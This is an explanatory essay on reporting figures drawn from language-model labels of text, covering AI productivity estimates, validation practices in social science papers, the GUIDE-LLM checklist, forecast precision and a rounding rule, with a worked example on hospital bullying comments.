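A reader of Anthropic's study can reasonably conclude that late-2025 models would have noticeably raised American productivity if everyone had used them for the tasks people already gave them. The evidence isn't precise enough to show whether the gain would have been half a percentage point a year or three. Readers may be tempted to draw the stronger conclusion that AI will double productivity growth, because the study's estimate of 1.8% a year equals the growth rate since 2019.

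Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge in their summary that the figure isn't a prediction and assumes that everybody adopts AI. They also think the time savings are probably overstated. But they suggest that the estimate might turn out to be "an approximate lower bound" because models would improve. That holds only if the figure is right for the models they studied, and two months later Anthropic's own adjustments lowered it to 1.0.

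Caveats tend to get lost when a figure is repeated. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says* opened by reporting that 90-minute tasks are "now finished roughly 80% faster", without mentioning in that sentence that Claude had estimated both times. The wording also changes the size of the claim. Working 80% faster means getting 1.8 times as much done in an hour, whereas cutting the time by 80% means getting five times as much done. Anthropic's summary describes Claude as speeding up tasks "by about 80%", which makes the two easy to confuse.

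METR's range is harder to misquote as a fact about the economy, and the label "upper bound" makes clear that the estimates are probably too high. Each end of "between 1.5 and 13" is an upper bound for a different person, though the range looks like an interval that contains the true answer. The real gain of the person at the bottom could well be less than 1.5. The range supports the conclusion that these seven people didn't become 100 times more productive, and that most of them probably saved some time on the tasks they gave to Claude Code. Economists can't use it to model national growth. It also doesn't measure how much more valuable the work was, which is why METR (2026) asked people about speed and value separately in a survey that May.

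Anthropic's economists have since moved away from a single figure. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper McCrory co-wrote, describes three possible paths to 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth, and people use it for just 4% of tasks by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising. Researchers can measure all three without asking Claude for estimates.

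## How to report a number that a model drew from text

Researchers who publish numbers from a language model usually check them, but seldom in a way that shows how far off they might be. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals, mostly in political science, psychology and sociology, between 2022 and September 2025. In 27 of them, researchers had prompted a model to assign a number or category to a social concept, such as the sentiment of a tweet. Those papers contain 50 such tasks, 38 of them central to the paper's claims.

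For eight of the 50 tasks, the papers report no validation. For most of the others, researchers compared the model's labels with another measure of the same concept, usually human labels, but many of the comparisons were weak. They often reported percentage agreement, which doesn't correct for agreement by chance. For six tasks, they didn't report how well the human coders agreed with each other. For six, they compared the model with an off-the-shelf tool, such as a program that counts emotional words, without checking that the tool worked on their texts.

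One comparison of model and human labels used 50 of 68,000 posts. If the model had matched the human label on 45, its accuracy would have been 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. If 6% of the posts belonged to a category, the 50 would have contained about three of them, too few to show whether the model could find such posts.

Desai and colleagues also counted how many tasks came with the details that another researcher would need:

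| Detail | Tasks that reported it, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Model | 48 |
| Prompt | 45 |
| Settings such as temperature | 26 |
| What happened when the model gave no usable answer | 21 |
| How the researchers extracted a number from the answer | 6 |

Details that a paper leaves out can affect its result. One study asked a model, among other things, whether posts were offensive, and discarded data that set off a content filter. Suppose 1,200 of 10,000 posts are offensive and a filter blocks 300 posts, 250 of them offensive. Even if the model labels every remaining post correctly, the estimate will be 9.8% instead of 12%. Readers can only notice this if the researchers report how many posts they dropped.

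In 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Only four prompts specified what to include and exclude. There is no exact figure for "offensive posts" until someone decides what counts as offensive.

The review has some weaknesses. Two people each coded half of the papers, and the lead coder then checked the other's half. Desai and colleagues don't report how well the two agreed, although they recommend doing so. Their text gives 39 tasks for the most common kind of validation, but their chart gives 38. Errors of that size wouldn't change the overall findings. The researchers also didn't count how many papers allowed for the model's mistakes in their margins of error, which would have been the most useful figure for judging false precision.

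### What the proposed rules ask for

*Large Language Model Hacking* sets the strictest rules. It recommends that researchers write down their hypotheses and their criteria for choosing a model, prompt and settings before the analysis, then report every combination they tried and release both the model's labels and the human ones. It also recommends publishing the whole spread of effect sizes and p-values across specifications instead of one result. Adding a few weak models would widen that spread, so the list of specifications also needs to be fixed in advance. The spread can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, such as the one that reversed the party gap in uncivil tweets.

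Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers first write the codebook, apply it by hand to a small random sample and fix the rules that cause problems. They also advise researchers to then check which models can follow the rules, and to review texts on which those models disagree before labelling the whole corpus.

In eight of the papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed, researchers adjusted their prompts by trial and error until the output matched reference labels. If researchers then measure accuracy on the same texts, the result will be too high, because they kept whichever wording happened to suit those texts. A team can avoid this by improving the prompt on one batch of hand-labelled texts and measuring the errors on another batch it hasn't used.

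In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) tried to find rules that most researchers would accept. They had 68 experts rate 29 possible items. After some items were merged and reworded, 80 experts voted on the remaining 22. The 14 items that received more than two-thirds of the votes form a checklist called GUIDE-LLM. All 80 experts voted to include the exact model version, 79 voted for the exact prompt, and 68 voted for human validation.

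Two of the items that failed would have helped with false precision. One, a comparison with other models or methods, got 39 votes. The other, on bias or other systematic differences in the model's behaviour, got 48 and would cover errors that vary between groups of speakers. Both are now optional. Some experts told the organisers that they had voted against items they considered important because the items didn't apply to every study.

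Researchers who fill in the *GUIDE-LLM* form should, according to its notes on human validation, explain how they chose the outputs to check, and whether reviewers labelled texts independently or only approved or edited the model's answers. The evaluators of the British government's Consult tool would have had to state that their reviewers started from Consult's labels. Researchers should also explain how they extracted a number from a phrase such as "3.5 seconds". But the form sets no minimum sample size or level of agreement, and researchers can answer "N/A".

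Medicine has a separate checklist, TRIPOD-LLM. According to Feuerriegel and colleagues, it covers matters such as model versions, evaluation metrics, human oversight and patient characteristics, and many of its items don't apply to studies that label texts.

None of these rules is binding on its own. Desai and colleagues want journals to require disclosure from authors who use model measurements, just as journals already expect survey researchers to report their questions and sampling. The table compares the three sets of rules that apply most directly to numbers drawn from text.

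| Question | *Large Language Model Hacking* | Desai and colleagues | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model and prompt? | Report all that were tried | Report | Report |
| Human labels? | As many expert labels as possible | Several trained coders, with agreement corrected for chance | Describe any checks |
| Choices fixed in advance? | Yes | Not covered | Say whether prompt changes were planned |
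| Results from other specifications? | Report | Not covered | Optional |
| Model's errors included in the margin? | Depends on which errors matter most | Not required | Not covered |
| How many digits? | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The papers agree on disclosure and the value of human labels, but differ on how much detail to put in the prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* recommends detailed task descriptions. Desai and colleagues cite work by Halterman and Keith in which detailed definitions sometimes made a model's labels worse. They suggest that researchers write a precise definition mainly to validate the labels, whether or not it goes into the prompt. Researchers can use a validation sample to find out which prompt works better for a particular task.

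Desai and colleagues are also unenthusiastic about correcting a model's figures with human labels, because the improvements "tend to be small". The gain in precision is small when the model is poor. In the example of 10,000 staff comments, the corrected margin was only slightly narrower than the margin from the hand labels alone. But the correction also moved the estimate from 14.0% to 5.8%, a substantial improvement for anyone who had planned to publish the model's figure.

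A researcher could fill in every item of GUIDE-LLM for that example and still publish "14.0%, plus or minus 0.7". For the human validation item, the researcher could truthfully write that the model agreed with a human reader on 89% of 500 comments. Readers couldn't tell from the 89% that nearly all the model's mistakes were wrong flags. If the researcher instead gave the counts of correct flags, wrong flags and missed reports, readers could see that the model flagged far too many comments and could calculate a better figure.

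Ludwig and colleagues go further than the checklist and advise researchers not to base estimates on a model's labels when they can't check its errors. GABRIEL's developers have moved closer to this position.

### Digits or words

Since none of these rules covers rounding, a researcher has to decide how many digits to publish. American intelligence analysts, who have to tell officials how likely an event is, have argued over a similar question for decades, and many prefer words to numbers. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that exact numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". A model's score of 67 for populism in a speech can also imply too much rigor.

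Words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's probability of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", while Kennedy took the phrase to mean that the odds were favourable.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells this story and tests whether the digits in people's forecasts contain real information. It uses data from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence services. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They gave each forecast as a percentage.

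The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into ranges and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range. Three ranges correspond to the low, moderate and high "confidence" in intelligence reports, so a forecast of 72% became 83.3%. Two ranges correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which only imply that something is likely. The table gives the average increase in Brier score per question, and a higher score means a worse forecast.

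| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Seven ranges (official American scale) | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 12% | 31% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 18% | 49% |
| "Superforecasters" (top 2%) | 0.093 | 6% | 236% | 562% |

Rounding forecasts to two or three ranges clearly lost information. Rounding to the official seven-step scale lost very little, except for the best forecasters. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, rose by very large percentages partly because they were nearly certain, and right, on some questions. A forecast of 1% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding it to 16.7%, the midpoint of the lowest of three ranges, raises the score to 0.028, which is almost 300 times as high but still good. On the median question, superforecasters'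 scores rose by 55% with three ranges and by 142% with two.

The study also estimated how finely the forecasters could distinguish probabilities, by finding the smallest number of equal ranges to which forecasts could be rounded without making the typical forecast measurably worse. The average was 6 per question for the whole group and 11 for each superforecaster, or about 9 percentage points per range. The method was designed to err on the low side, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher. But these results are much better evidence for writing "70%" instead of "likely" than for writing "71%" instead of "70%". The forecasters also seem to have seen little use in such small differences, since about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five.

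Nobody in the study forecast in words. Friedman and colleagues assumed that a reader would take each phrase to mean the middle of its range. Kennedy's misreading suggests that real readers do worse, so vague words probably cause more error than the study found.

The forecasters were all people, and a model's digits might contain more or less information than theirs. Anyone with a model's forecasts on questions that have since been settled can run the same test. The result depends heavily on calibration. The small Google model that Cacioli trained was right on 77% of the answers it marked 95% and on 22% of those it marked 5%. Rounding its confidence to three ranges would turn 95% into 83% and 5% into 17%, both closer to how often it was right, so its Brier score would improve. Dai and Wang's larger models were also better calibrated on a scale from 0 to 20 than from 0 to 100. For models like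 these, the extra digits add little or do harm.

Even in the human tournament, rounding forecasts below 15% or above 85% slightly improved the group's score on the typical question, probably because many people were overconfident.

### A rounding rule

The tournament is an argument against rounding individual forecasts and, by extension, the scores in a dataset. It doesn't show that a published average needs many digits, because the researcher can print a margin of error beside it. This suggests keeping full precision in the data and calculations, but writing the published margin of error with one significant digit, rounding the estimate to the same decimal place, and saying which sources of error the margin includes.

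| Calculated | Published |
|---|---|
| 47.3%, margin 23 points | About 50% (20 to 70) |
| 35.8%, margin 8.6 points | About 36% (27 to 44) |
| 5.8%, margin 1.8 points | About 6% (4 to 8) |
| 0.42%, margin 0.16 points | About 0.4% (0.3 to 0.6) |

The ends of each range come from the unrounded figures. The decimal place in the last row is justified, and rounding to a whole number would give 0%. In the first row, even the tens digit is uncertain, and "roughly half, but possibly as little as a fifth" would be just as useful to a reader.

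Many scientists keep a second digit when the margin begins with a 1, so they would write 5.8% plus or minus 1.8. The second digit is harder to justify for model labels, because the 1.8 depends on only six missed reports in the sample and was calculated as if the person who read the comments had made no mistakes.

Rounding too early causes errors. If the shares at two hospitals are 14.4% and 15.6%, the gap is 1.2 points, but subtracting the rounded figures gives 2. The margin of error should also be calculated for the gap itself. Suppose the shares are 5.8% and 8.8%, each with a margin of 1.8 points. The published ranges, 4 to 8 and 7 to 11, overlap, so a reader might conclude that the two shares could be the same. But the margin for the 3-point gap is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so the gap is between 0.5 and 5.5 points and is probably real.

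A complete count can keep all its digits because it involves no estimate. In the GUIDE-LLM vote, 53 of 80 experts wanted researchers to share conversation transcripts, one short of the threshold of 54. Rounding the result to 70% would have made it look like a pass, so "53 of 80" is clearer than any percentage.

Readers need to know which sources of error a range covers as much as they need to know its width. METR's range for its staff's time savings, for example, was wide but left out GPT-5's own error. For a share calculated from model labels, the researcher should mention the choice of texts, the labelling errors, the specification and the ambiguous texts. If the ambiguous texts alone could move the share by many points, the researcher should publish the range they produce instead of a single figure.

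### "14.0%" rewritten

The model in the staff survey flagged 1,400 of 10,000 comments as reports of bullying, and the hospital group's first draft might simply have said that 14.0% of comments reported bullying. With the hand-labelled sample and the correction, the report could read:

> About 6% of the 10,000 comments report bullying (95% range: 4% to 8%). One trained reader labelled 500 randomly chosen comments without seeing the model's labels, and found 29 reports of bullying. The model flagged 70 of the 500, 23 of them correctly, and missed 6. It flagged 1,400 of all 10,000 comments, and the team used the 500 hand labels to correct that figure. The team chose the model, the prompt and the correction method before drawing the sample. The appendix gives the model's dated version, the prompt and the codebook. The range covers the model's errors and chance in the choice of the 500 comments.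 It doesn't cover mistakes by the reader or comments that could fairly count either way.

In a summary or headline, the team could shorten this to "about 6% (4 to 8), based on model labels corrected with 500 hand-read comments". The team should not shorten it to "6%", because the next person to quote the figure won't know that it is uncertain.

If the team tried other models, it should list them with their corrected estimates, which should mostly agree to within the stated range. If the team reports only uncorrected figures, the results from other models matter much more, because they are the reader's only clue to how much the specification affects the estimate.

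The range also applies only to this survey, so the hospital group will need to read a new sample if it runs the same model on next year's comments.

### What a small project can afford

These demands are heavy for a charity with one analyst or a student with a term to finish. Experts in Feuerriegel and colleagues' survey repeatedly asked for a shorter checklist, and the team acknowledges that a long one can encourage people to tick boxes without thinking. But most of the 14 items in the final checklist take only a sentence each. Recording the model's dated version takes almost no effort if somebody does it on the day. Human validation is the only item that takes a lot of work, and it would have caught the 14.0%.

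Reading the comments may take less time than it sounds. At a minute each, 500 comments take a little over eight hours and 100 take under two. A sample of 100 would contain about six reports of bullying, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. That is too wide for most purposes, but it excludes 14%.

A small team should therefore spend its time on reading before comparing models. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, using human labels to choose the best of 18 models lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by only about 4 percentage points, compared with using GPT-4o for everything. According to the same paper, a strong model's labels can help a team that can collect only a few human ones. A dated note stating the codebook, the model and the planned comparison would provide most of the benefit of preregistration and take an afternoon at most.

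A model is sometimes hardly needed when the corpus is small. With 120 interviews, a person could read them all and use the model as a second reader to catch slips. If there is only time to read 50, chosen at random, and 18 of those nurses left because of their shifts, the estimate is 36% with a margin of about 10 points. The analyst can publish "about 36% (26 to 46)" without using a model.

The hardest case is estimating how common a rare category is in a large corpus. If one comment in 200 reports bullying, 500 random comments will contain two or three reports on average, and the margin of error will be larger than the share itself. It helps to read a higher proportion of the comments that the model flagged, as long as the team records the sampling rates and corrects for them. The team will still learn little about the reports that the model missed, and may have to report only an upper limit,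 such as "fewer than 2% of comments".

If nobody can read any of the texts, the analyst can still report what the model did: "The model flagged 1,400 of 10,000 comments as possible reports of bullying, and nobody has checked them." The count is exact, and the flags can help a manager choose which comments to read first. But the count doesn't estimate how much bullying there is, so the analyst shouldn't turn it into a percentage of staff, compare it between hospitals or plot it against last year's figure.
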